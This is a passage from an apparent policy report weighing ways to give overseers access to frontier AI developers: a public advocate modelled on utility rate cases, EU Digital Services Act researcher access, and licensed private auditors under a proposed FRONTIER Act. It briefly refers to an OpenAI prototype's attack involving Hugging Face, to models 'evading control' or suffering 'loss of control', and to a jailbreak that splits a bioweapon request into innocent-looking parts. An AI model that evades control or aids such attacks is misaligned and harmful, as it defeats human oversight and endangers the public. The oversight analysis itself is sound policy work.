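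The parties began with discovery, in which each can demand documents and written answers from the others. The Office of Public Counsel could ask 750 written questions. By April 1 it had asked 582, and it requested a limit of 1,500 because the case involved almost $10 billion. FPL called the existing limit sufficient. The Florida Public Service Commission's *Order No. PSC-2025-0133-PCO-EI* (2025) raised the limit to 850. In June the office asked for 950, partly because FPL had applied, after the office filed its evidence, to buy a gas-fired power plant. FPL accused the office of "serving an avalanche of questions early in the proceeding", and the commission's *Order No. PSC-2025-0264-PCO-EI* (2025) allowed 900. Each ruling took about two weeks. FPL (2025) reported that by August it had responded to more than 3,000 questions and document requests from 13 parties, and that its witnesses had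 taken part in more than 30 depositions, which are interviews under oath before a hearing.

Some of the answers contained commercial secrets. FPL asked the Florida Public Service Commission to classify them as confidential, and the commission did so in *Order No. PSC-2025-0237-CFO-EI* (2025). The advocate can still use confidential material, but the public cannot read it. Florida also has a quicker device, the temporary protective order, for files that a utility opens to the advocate before the commission has ruled on them. The commission granted one in another FPL case in *Order No. PSC-2026-0178-CFO-EI* (2026). The advocate is a public body, so without such protection anyone might obtain the files from it under the state's public records law.

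Secrecy made the advocate's own argument harder to follow. Its expert witnesses concluded that FPL had justified only $105.6 million in increases. E&E News' *Florida’s public counsel challenges FPL’s $2.6B rate hike request* gave no details because the commission had classified the summary testimony of the office's accountant as confidential, so customers had to take their advocate's central figure largely on trust.

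On August 8, three days before the hearing was due to start, FPL announced a settlement. The other signatories were mostly businesses and large customers, along with one clean energy group. The Office of Public Counsel and the consumer groups refused to sign and filed a rival settlement with smaller increases. The commission's chairman, Mike La Rosa, dismissed it on the ground that FPL was an "indispensable party to any settlement", as CBS News reported. FPL therefore had a veto over settlements that the Office of Public Counsel, the public's advocate, did not have.

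The office then tried to find out what the signatories had gained. It gave notice that it would question each of them on 12 topics, including any "tangible and intangible benefits" from signing. In the Florida Public Service Commission's *Order No. PSC-2025-0354-PCO-EI* (2025), La Rosa blocked the questioning, holding that settlement talks were confidential and that the topics were too broad. He let three of the consumer and environmental groups question the signatories on six narrower topics, and the office could join in. A later attempt to make the signatories answer discovery requests also failed, in the commission's *Order No. PSC-2025-0367-PCO-EI* (2025).

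The hearing took nine days in October. The commission admitted 862 exhibits and the testimony of 52 witnesses, and on November 20 it unanimously approved the settlement. It had to give fuller reasons than it once did because consumer groups had appealed against FPL's previous settlement. In 2023 the Florida Supreme Court sent that settlement back to the commission, saying the commission had not shown why it was in the public interest. WUSF (2024) reports that the commission responded with a more extensive order supporting the earlier settlement.

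In February 2026 the opponents asked the commission to reconsider. It corrected a statement that no party had filed testimony on FPL's energy-saving record, but kept its approval. The office has since asked the Florida Supreme Court to overturn the decision (Carroll (2026), in *Fla. agency asks Supreme Court to overturn FPL rate hike*). It argues that business elites made a lucrative deal for themselves while raising bills for households and small businesses (Meszaros (2026), in *Florida consumer advocate challenges FPL's historic $7 billion rate hike*). By then almost 21 months had passed since FPL's application.

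The office lost nearly every contested step, but it still obtained answers to hundreds of questions, put its experts' evidence on the record and took the regulator to court. METR had no right to do any of these things at OpenAI. Such offices may also save customers money. RMI cites a study that put the saving at 3.6 percent of household bills.

### Adapting the office to AI

Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology policy, has made the nearest published proposal. It wants a federal commission to regulate online platforms and generative AI, with powers over competition, consumer protection and research. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025) reports that Senate bills for such commissions in 2022 and 2023 did not advance. A commission like this would decide cases and might be a good place for an advocate to argue them. The advocate is an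 original adaptation of the utility model. It has no sponsor or draft bill, and some of its parts fit AI better than others.

Utility customers are easy to identify because they receive a bill, but the people most exposed to a frontier model may never have used it. If hackers use a model to help shut down a hospital, the patients will have no contract with the developer. An AI advocate would therefore have to represent the whole public, not only users. The argument from small individual stakes is at least as strong for AI as for electricity. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage in the United States, the expected loss is $1 billion, or about $3 per person, and few people would read a safety report over so small an amount.

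Members of the public have different interests, however. Some would benefit from the early release of a model that is good at medical research, while others would mainly bear the risk. Utility advocates have a milder version of this problem. Under net metering, households with solar panels get credit for the power they send to the grid, which can shift costs onto households without panels. Katz and Schneider found that the advocates they interviewed disagreed about whether such conflicts made it harder to represent customers. New Jersey's law suggests a solution: it directs its advocate to concentrate on consumers who would otherwise lack adequate representation. An AI advocate following that principle would represent the people who bear a model's risks, and businesses that wanted the model sooner could represent themselves, as Walmart did in Florida.

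The power to demand information would be easier to adapt. A legislature could copy section 309.5 almost word for word and apply it to frontier developers. The advocate could then demand test results, unredacted safety plans, incident logs and internal warnings. It could also ask questions that the METR agreement ruled out, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and contest poor answers. When OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, METR had to estimate how much was missing and hope the company would provide more. An advocate could have required OpenAI to explain under oath how it chose the 80, and taken any refusal to whoever ruled on objections.

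A new law would have to name someone to settle disputes over the advocate's questions. In California that person is a commissioner who already knows the industry, and Florida's chairman settled two such disputes in about two weeks each. The United States has no such commissioner for AI. A judge could do the job, but would probably be slower and know less about models. The law would also need to name everyone who must answer. Cloud providers and outside evaluators may hold important records, and if the law mentioned only developers, they could object, as Resource Innovations did, that it doesn't cover them.

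Documents and answers would sometimes not be enough. A utility advocate can argue about the cost of a power plant without operating it, but an AI advocate might have to run a model to find out whether a safeguard works. It could do this without its own laboratory by hiring an outside evaluator, as utility advocates hire experts when a case requires them. The evaluator would test the model under a protective order and testify about the results. This should cost much less than the hundreds of permanent staff that a public inspectorate might need, and a fee on developers, like the one on Ohio's utilities, could cover it. Finding willing experts might be harder than paying them, because an evaluator that depends on developers' invitations would be reluctant to testify against one.

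### Finding a decision to argue over

The main difficulty is that an advocate needs a proceeding in which to present evidence. A utility cannot raise its rates until the commission agrees, so the advocate gets a major case every few years, and the company has to produce evidence to win. In the United States, no general law requires a frontier developer to win approval at a hearing before it releases a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety plans and incident reports, but neither makes release depend on an official's consent. Under these laws, an advocate with the power in section 309.5 could collect good evidence but would have no proceeding in which to use it.

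Katz and Schneider interviewed ten current and former advocates and found that formal cases are no longer the main focus of many advocates' work. They now spend much of their time in working groups, legislative hearings and press conferences. This is somewhat encouraging, because an AI advocate could do all of that from its first day. But a utility that refuses to compromise in a working group knows that it may face the same advocate at its next rate case. An AI developer would not face that risk, so the advocate would have to rely on publicity, much as METR did.

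Legislatures could create something closer to a rate case by requiring hearings on risk frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework and review it at least once a year, but each developer conducts its own review. An agency could instead hold an annual hearing, give the advocate a right to evidence beforehand, and reject a framework it found inadequate. Without the power to reject, the hearing would largely be a consultation. Speed is also a problem, because FPL's case took almost nine months to reach a vote, and a developer can release several models in that time. Holding hearings on the framework rather than on each model would reduce the delay, but the advocate would often be arguing about a company's rules while its newest model was already in use.

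Disputes over redaction would require less new law. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the documents they publish. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. FPL had to ask the commission to classify its answers as confidential, whereas a developer in California first decides for itself what to withhold. An advocate with access to the full text could ask a judge to restore passages that the developer had no good reason to remove. This would be useful but modest, since winning would let the public read more without requiring the developer to change its practices.

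The European Commission can restrict or recall a model under Article 93 of the AI Act, but the Act gives nobody the job of arguing for the public. An advocate could request such an order and answer the provider's objections. It would need most of its evidence in advance, because there would be no time for months of questions in an emergency. This is a good reason to give it a power to compel access like that of California's utility advocate, and to state clearly that the power applies even when no case is open.

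An advocate in Europe could also face the problem that Florida's had. If the Commission closed a matter by accepting commitments in a "structured dialogue", an advocate with no right to take part could be excluded from the talks that ended its case. American advocates would face a different obstacle, because they would probably have to ask a court for an injunction under laws not written with AI in mind.

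An advocate could also take part in inquiries into incidents, if their rules allow it. The National Transportation Safety Board lets manufacturers and airlines help it gather facts, but it excludes lawyers and anyone who represents claimants, because its purpose is to find causes, not to assign blame. British public inquiries are more open to argument. A person or body with a significant interest can become a "core participant", who sees evidence in advance, makes opening and closing statements, and may get permission to question witnesses. An advocate with that status in an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack could have pressed for evidence about the weeks before June 26, which METR's agreement left out. The advocate would also need a right to request an inquiry, since the attack did not meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

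The Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would give an advocate more regular opportunities to intervene. Deployment would depend on compliance with the Department of Energy's program, so each compliance finding would be worth contesting. Congress could let an advocate see the department's evidence, question the developer and appeal. This would create the three-sided arrangement of regulator, company and public representative that theorists call tripartism. The advocate's staff would need security clearances because some of the tests would be classified.

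## The case for vetted researchers, as under the Digital Services Act

Under a public inspectorate or a statutory advocate, one office would have access and decide what to investigate. The third proposal would give access to many outside researchers, mostly at universities and non-profits. The European Union already has such a scheme in Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. In August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the Act's strictest tier of rules, which includes Article 40.

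### Why many researchers might do better than one office

Outside researchers choose their own questions, and sometimes take up a subject before regulators do. In late October 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of algorithms, applied for Google's internal data on AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the links in Google search results. As AlgorithmWatch explains in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, it wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read the summary and stay on Google. Six months later, after newspaper publishers complained, Italy's communications regulator asked the Commission to investigate the same feature (Reuters, *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026)).

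Researchers may be more useful for finding out whether a remedy works. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, gives the example of Meta, which agreed in a legal settlement in August 2026 to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers. She asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures succeed. A regulator that negotiated or approved a remedy has some interest in finding that it worked, while an outside researcher can report a failure without admitting a mistake.

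Another advantage of vetted researchers is that the DSA requires them to commit to publishing their results free of charge, whereas an attorney general's office can choose not to publish what it collects.

Many teams are also harder to capture than one office. Suppose a company had a one-in-three chance of winning over any overseer with grants, job offers or friendly treatment. Its chance of winning over all five of five independent teams would be (1/3)^5, or 1 in 243. Real teams are less independent, because they may share a funder or all need one authority's approval, and the company could try to win over the funder or the authority instead.

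Supporters want a legal right because companies have withdrawn voluntary access before. Boutopoulou notes that Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, the next year. According to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), platforms have been restricting access further, partly to stop rival AI companies from training on their data.

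### Public and non-public data

Article 40 applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Art. 40 DSA*, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). It offers researchers two routes to these services' data.

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see in the service's interface, such as public posts. A right to this data is useful because companies can block "scraping", or automated bulk collection. *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) explains that the provision allows researchers to scrape. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must give access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. They do not have to belong to a research organization.

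Under Articles 40(4) to 40(11), researchers need a public authority's approval to access non-public data. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a secondary law that the European Commission adopted under powers in the Act, sets out the details. It gives examples of what researchers can request: what individual users saw and how they responded, the data behind personalized recommendations, records of changes to content moderation, and the results of tests on new features before launch. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can also request data that the catalogues leave out.

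An applicant for non-public data has to meet several tests:

- **Affiliation.** Every applicant must belong to a research organization. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, explains that this can include a civil society group if it conducts scientific research mainly to support a public interest mission.
- **Commercial independence.** Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, and disclosing such interests is not enough. The delegated act narrows this to interests relevant to the project and accepts a signed declaration as evidence.
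- **Funding.** The application must disclose who is paying for the research, and should include the amount and the duration.
- **Data security.** Applicants must identify the risks to confidentiality and personal data and describe how they will control them.
- **Purpose.** The research must help to detect or understand "systemic risks" in the EU, or assess what the company is doing about them, and the applicant must need the data for it. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list these risks, which include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and mental well-being.

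The purpose test rules out some research that academics would like to do, but the list of risks is so broad that a competent applicant can probably fit most serious research questions into it.

### One application from start to finish

AlgorithmWatch had already tried to use Article 40 on February 17, 2024, the day the right was supposed to begin, when it requested data on the use of chatbots before that year's European Parliament elections. The Commission had not yet adopted the delegated act, and researchers could not use the right until October 29, 2025, more than a year after the elections. AlgorithmWatch made its Google request that week.

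Researchers apply through an online portal run by the Commission. They can apply to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the DSA, either in their own country or in the country where the company has its EU base. AlgorithmWatch chose the German coordinator, which can only make an initial assessment. The coordinator in the company's country then decides, which for Google is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research center, points out that much of the work falls on this one regulator because most of the largest services are based in Ireland.

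If the application passes, the coordinator gives the applicants vetted researcher status for that project only. It also sends the company a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, how the company must deliver it, and the start and end dates for access. The coordinator publishes an overview on the portal so other researchers can see which applications have succeeded, but it does not publish rejected ones.

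The company can then ask for an amendment on the grounds that it does not have access to the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose another way of giving access, or other data that would serve the same purpose. If it claims that sharing would be dangerous, the coordinator considers how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the delivery arrangements already reduce it. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations can justify changing how the company provides the data, but do not automatically justify a refusal.

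A company that disagrees with the coordinator's decision can request mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and if mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. Coimisiún na Meán notes that the law gives the company no express right to refuse or appeal. However, the delegated act preserves the right to go to court during mediation.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
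|---|---|---|
| Decision on the application | Coordinator in the company's country | 80 working days, which the coordinator can extend if it gives reasons |
| Request for amendment | Company | 15 days |
| Decision on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Request for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Choosing a mediator and starting | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Both | 40 working days |

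If every stage takes its full time, the process lasts about 33 weeks, or nearly eight months, plus the time the coordinator allows for delivery. It decides only one team's access to one set of data, whereas Florida Power & Light's rate case set a whole company's prices and took about nine months to reach a vote. Researchers who want to compare two platforms must file two applications.

The company can deliver the data by file transfer. For sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a closed computer system where researchers can analyze the data but not remove them. The operator, whether the company or a third party, must give each researcher an individual account, log all access and supply enough computing power for the project. The company must also provide the documentation researchers need to understand the data, and it cannot restrict standard analytical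 tools unless the reasoned request mentions the restriction.

Researchers face strict conditions once they receive the data. They may use it only for the approved project, and adding a colleague to the team requires a new application. They cannot share it even with a scientific journal's reviewers, who therefore cannot rerun the analysis before publication. Another team could apply for the same data afterwards and check the result, but that might take most of a year. Publication is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, because readers can see the findings long before anyone else can test them.

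The deadline for a decision on the Google request was in late February 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access for its investigation, but it is unclear whether Google has delivered the data.

### Regulators' own powers and an American bill

Under the DSA, regulators can get information from companies without relying on researchers. Article 40(1) lets the Commission or the coordinator in the company's country demand any data needed to monitor compliance with the Act, and Article 40(3) lets them require the company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Vetted researchers have a right to documentation for the data they receive, but not to an explanation of that kind.

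Article 40(2), however, lets regulators use the data only to monitor and assess compliance. Researchers can study a risk even when nobody suspects a company of breaking the law, which is perhaps the best reason to give both regulators and researchers access. If social media harmed teenagers' sleep through a feature that complied with every rule, a compliance team would have little reason to look for the effect. But a researcher who found it would have no power to change the feature, and AlgorithmWatch itself says it needs more confidence that findings under Article 40 will lead to enforcement.

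A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), would create a similar right. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, introduced it on December 1, 2025. Researchers would submit proposals to the National Science Foundation, and social media companies would have to make approved research possible, subject to privacy protections (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency*, 2026). PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, describes the approvals as a joint process with the Federal Trade Commission, open to researchers at American universities and non-profits.

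A science agency has long experience judging research proposals, which European media regulators mostly lack. Under the bill, anyone could also see some information without applying, including a library of advertisements, statistics on content moderation, and descriptions of how platforms rank and recommend content. The bill would protect researchers from liability for scraping public information if they followed privacy rules.

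According to PolicyRisk, researchers could not obtain direct messages, biometric data or precise locations under the bill. Excluding private messages is sensible for social media, where researchers mostly study public posts. Nearly every chatbot conversation is private, so the same exclusion in an AI law could remove most of the evidence. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and faces the same January deadline as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

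### What ChatGPT's designation covers

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has to comply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. No other chatbot had this status, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026), and Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), a guide last updated on October 18, lists no later additions.

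Although ChatGPT is a chatbot, it counts as a search engine under the DSA because it can now search the web and the DSA has no category for large AI services, Bruns (2026) explains in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reporting a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number of people in the EU who use the search function at 159.1 million, only part of ChatGPT's audience there.

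It is unsettled whether the designation covers conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. But the DSA also makes a company assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function may qualify. The answer will affect researchers because Article 40(4) ties their projects to the same risks. They could study how ChatGPT responds to teenagers in distress if chat is a related system, but otherwise they may have to limit themselves to answers that involved a web search.

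From January, even on the narrow reading, a vetted researcher could ask for information such as how ChatGPT chooses and ranks its sources, how often users follow its links to news sites, or what OpenAI learned from testing a new search feature before launch. OpenAI had announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe a few weeks before the designation, so a researcher could also ask for data on whether advertising affects which products ChatGPT recommends.

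The right to public data under Article 40(12) will probably be less useful. Anyone can collect public posts on a social network, but a chatbot's answer is usually visible only to the person who asked the question. The provision was not written for services that generate content on request, and OpenAI could argue that it covers very little of ChatGPT.

None of this would have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's prototype was not part of a search engine or any other service on the market.

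### From records to models

Article 40 provides access to records, which show what a service did and what the company knew. An overseer of a frontier model often needs to know how the model would behave in a situation that has not arisen yet, and has to run the model to find out.

The DSA might not give researchers that right even for a designated service, because it does not define "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examined how companies interpreted the word in consultation responses covering 15 of the 25 services then designated. Amazon and Booking.com argued that it should mean only quantitative raw datasets. Meta insisted that companies should not have to create new data. On Meta's reading, researchers could obtain a chatbot's past answers but could not ask it new questions, since each answer would be new data. A developer could also seek to amend a request on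 Article 40's first ground, that it does not have access to the data, because the model has not yet given the answers.

The weights are stored numbers, so they count as data in the ordinary sense, but they are also a developer's most valuable secret, and the developer would certainly object on the second ground. A law for AI should therefore name the model as well as the data. Article 92 of the AI Act does this for the Commission by providing for access through an API. A version for researchers could add a right to read the model's raw reasoning and, for projects that need it, to inspect activations. It would also have to require developers to keep old models working for a set period. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype after the attack, so a team that won approval 80 working days later could not have run it.

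Researchers would also need more freedom to change their requests. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) criticizes the DSA for requiring very specific requests from people who can see little of the systems involved. *Seeing in the dark* similarly argues for broad access because researchers cannot know in advance which data they will need. The METR investigation supports these arguments, since METR learned what it was missing only by analyzing what it already had. According to Coimisiún na Meán, the DSA has no express procedure for researchers to amend a request once the company has received it, so a team in METR's position might have had to submit a new application.

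#### Misuse

A leak of social media data mainly harms the people in the dataset, while a leaked frontier model could help strangers attack a hospital. Article 40 requires researchers to show that they can keep data safe, but its conditions were not designed for deciding whether someone should learn how to remove a model's safeguards.

Having many researchers protects against capture but makes this problem worse. If 50 teams held copies of a model and each had a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they are a strong argument against sending weights to universities. Secure processing environments avoid most of the danger, because the weights stay in one place and the operator can log what each researcher does. Researchers could even study activations there without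 copying the model.

Some findings, however, would be dangerous to publish even if the research took place in a secure environment. A team that found a reliable way to make a model explain how to build a biological weapon could not responsibly publish the method, yet the DSA requires it to make its results public. A law for AI could require the team to publish the existence and seriousness of the weakness but withhold the method. The public authority would have to settle any dispute over what to withhold, since a developer could otherwise call an embarrassing result dangerous. Media regulators are poorly equipped to make that decision. The delegated act lets coordinators consult independent experts, but a body like Britain's AI Security Institute would be a better choice to do the vetting.

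Such a body would have to decide how strictly to apply the test of commercial independence. Developers employ many of the people who know frontier models best, and give others grants or free computing power. Excluding all of them would leave far fewer researchers, many with less experience of the models. The delegated act's narrower test, which covers only interests relevant to the project, seems a better starting point. But the body should require more than a declaration from any researcher who could profit from knowing a model's weaknesses before its release.

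#### Computing costs

Most social media research needs only modest computing power, but experiments on a frontier model can be expensive. METR and Redwood used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days. Twenty projects on that scale would cost $8 million, a small sum for a frontier developer but far too much for most university departments.

The delegated act requires a secure environment to have enough computing power but does not specify who pays for it, although it makes the company pay for mediation. If researchers had to pay, only the richest institutions could use the right, and they would study a narrower range of questions. If developers had to pay without limit, they would have good reason to contest every application. Each developer could instead provide a fixed annual quota of computing power, which the public authority would divide among approved projects. This would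 at least make the cost predictable. The developer would still control the machines, so the authority would need to check that the model in the secure environment was the one customers or staff were using.

#### Access before release

The DSA applies to services that are already popular, but a model can do damage long before it reaches the threshold of 45 million users. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 and came under the Act's strictest rules almost four years later. Researchers can ask for the results of tests that a company ran before launching a feature, but they have no right to run their own tests before launch.

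A law for frontier AI would need a different trigger, such as the amount of computing used in training or the start of internal use. It would also need a much faster procedure, because 80 working days is long enough for a developer to finish testing a model and release it. The authority could keep a list of researchers it had already vetted and give them access to a new model within days, instead of vetting each project from the beginning. The AI Act's scientific panel is a little like this, although the Commission appoints its members and they advise the AI Office instead of pursuing their own research.

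A standing list would make the scheme less open. The same few dozen people would see most new models, developers would get to know them, and a student with an unusual question would have to wait until after release. The list could be reserved for urgent tests before release, and everyone else could use the slower route once a model was in use.

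## The case for licensed private auditors

The fourth proposal would create a profession of private auditors by law. A developer would have to hire a private firm to examine how it manages catastrophic risk, and give that firm whatever access it needed. The government would license these firms as independent verification organizations (IVOs) and penalize developers that refused them access. The most detailed version is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

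### Experts outside government

Supporters mainly argue that few people can do this work and governments struggle to hire them, though a public inspectorate might need hundreds. A private firm can match what developers pay, expand when there is more to audit, and bring in specialists for part of a job. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could hire a biosecurity laboratory to check one set of safeguards while remaining responsible for the whole assessment.

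Fortune (2026) carried a longer-term version of the argument, which is that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies that build the models, and legally required audits would give engineers and security researchers a reason to work elsewhere. The audits might also allow insurers to cover catastrophic AI risks, which they find difficult without a trusted outside assessment. This is plausible, but an insurer would need more detail than the public version of an audit is likely to contain, so it would have to ask the developer for the rest.

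Private auditors may also adapt to new technology faster than a statute can. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for not fixing detailed technical standards in law. Each firm applying for a license would propose its own tests and methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. The government would have to revoke the license if new technology made those methods obsolete. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, expects a competitive market of verifiers to develop. Competition may not improve audits, however, because a developer might prefer a lenient auditor, and there is evidence from other industries that auditors favor those who pay them. The scheme therefore depends heavily on how strictly the government grants and revokes licenses.

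### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and license the IVOs. It divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
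| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish a risk framework, register with the government and commission a compliance audit every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Retain an IVO for continuing assessment |

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

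The annual audit and the IVO's assessment have different purposes. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask each new model ten questions about biological weapons before release. A compliance auditor would check that the developer had asked them, while an IVO would have to judge whether ten were enough. The annual auditor doesn't need a license, only "demonstrated competence", which includes experience working with experts in frontier safety.

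An IVO would judge a developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers a model helping with weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

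This test requires a private firm to make a difficult judgment. If a model would probably save 10,000 lives through medical research but had a one in a thousand chance of causing a million deaths, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives, and the model would pass on a simple calculation. Many people would reject that trade-off, and an auditor has no special authority to accept it for them. The Under Secretary could narrow the auditor's discretion by setting minimum requirements, but the bill leaves the central judgment about acceptable risk largely to a firm the developer has hired.

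### What an IVO could see

A very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, and to any other information "reasonably necessary" for the work. The annual auditor would have a similar right. The access clause does not name model weights, but it is broad enough to cover them when an assessment requires it. It also covers the interviews that Article 92 of the EU's AI Act leaves out.

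"Reasonably necessary" is weaker than the wording in California's utility law, which lets the public advocate decide what it needs. If a developer called a request unreasonable, the IVO could not overrule the developer, and the bill names no official to settle the dispute quickly. The IVO could refer the refusal to the US Attorney General, who could ask a court for an injunction. The IVO would also have to describe in its report any material limit on its access.

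Developers could impose security protocols on both kinds of auditor. For the annual audit, they could require the auditor to work on their premises and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. Protocols for an IVO would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. An auditor might be able to review a policy document without taking notes, but could not analyze a thousand agent transcripts that way.

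The bill covers a developer's internal use of its models as well as their release, so it could have applied to the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack if OpenAI had used enough computing power to train it. The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, and the Under Secretary could then have ordered an extra assessment. An IVO could have demanded all the transcripts at the start, which METR had no power to do.

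### The timetable for an assessment

An IVO would report at least every six months. Suppose it reports on March 1 that a model gives detailed help with growing a dangerous virus if the user splits the request into innocent-looking parts. It recommends a new filter.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| By March 15 | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendation |
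| Within 7 days of that reply, so by March 22 | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate |
| By March 31 | The developer files its own report with the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the March 1 report |
| By September 1 | The IVO submits its next report |

The developer cannot edit the IVO's findings before the government sees them. The public would see less, because the developer must publish the original report but not the IVO's later opinion. If the developer promised the filter for August and the IVO called that too late, the public would know about the weakness but might never learn of the IVO's objection.

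If the IVO decided that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after finding again that the danger still exists.

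If circumstances changed and an IVO decided that an earlier favorable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to submit a supplemental report, without waiting for its next regular one. The developer would have seven days to respond, and the IVO another seven to give its opinion. The developer would have to send both the response and the opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report.

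These deadlines are short compared with the months that European researchers can wait for platform data, but the scheme would start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the day the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on work. Even if the Under Secretary licensed such an IVO as soon as the rules were ready, the first report might not arrive until two years after enactment. If no suitable firm applied, the duty to hire one would not begin. The annual compliance audits don't depend on licensing and would start a year after enactment.

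### Penalties and immunity

A developer that refused access, missed a deadline or misled the government in its response to an assessment could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. A year's refusal could cost $365 million. That is about 22 percent of average annual revenue for a company that only just qualified as very large, but less than 1 percent for one with revenue of $50 billion a year. The larger company would probably worry more about an injunction. Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

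The bill does not directly penalize a developer for rejecting an IVO's recommendations. A company could meet its duty to respond by replying on time and truthfully that it did not intend to add the filter. The Under Secretary's rules must specify when corrective action is mandatory, which may close part of this gap. Otherwise the government's main remedy would be an emergency order, and a weakness can be serious without being an imminent catastrophe.

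IVOs would be almost entirely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO knowingly approved a dangerous model and it caused $2 billion of damage without injuring anyone, the owners of the damaged property could not sue the IVO. Some protection makes practical sense, since one catastrophe could bankrupt an IVO. But a bill that protected IVOs only from claims of ordinary negligence would have addressed most of that concern.

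The threat of losing a license would have to provide much of the deterrence that lawsuits provide elsewhere. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified fail to meet the acceptable level. An IVO can keep its license by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives auditors a good reason to report weaknesses, even to clients who would rather not hear about them. It may also encourage auditors to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones harder to pick out.

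### Who pays and who reads the reports

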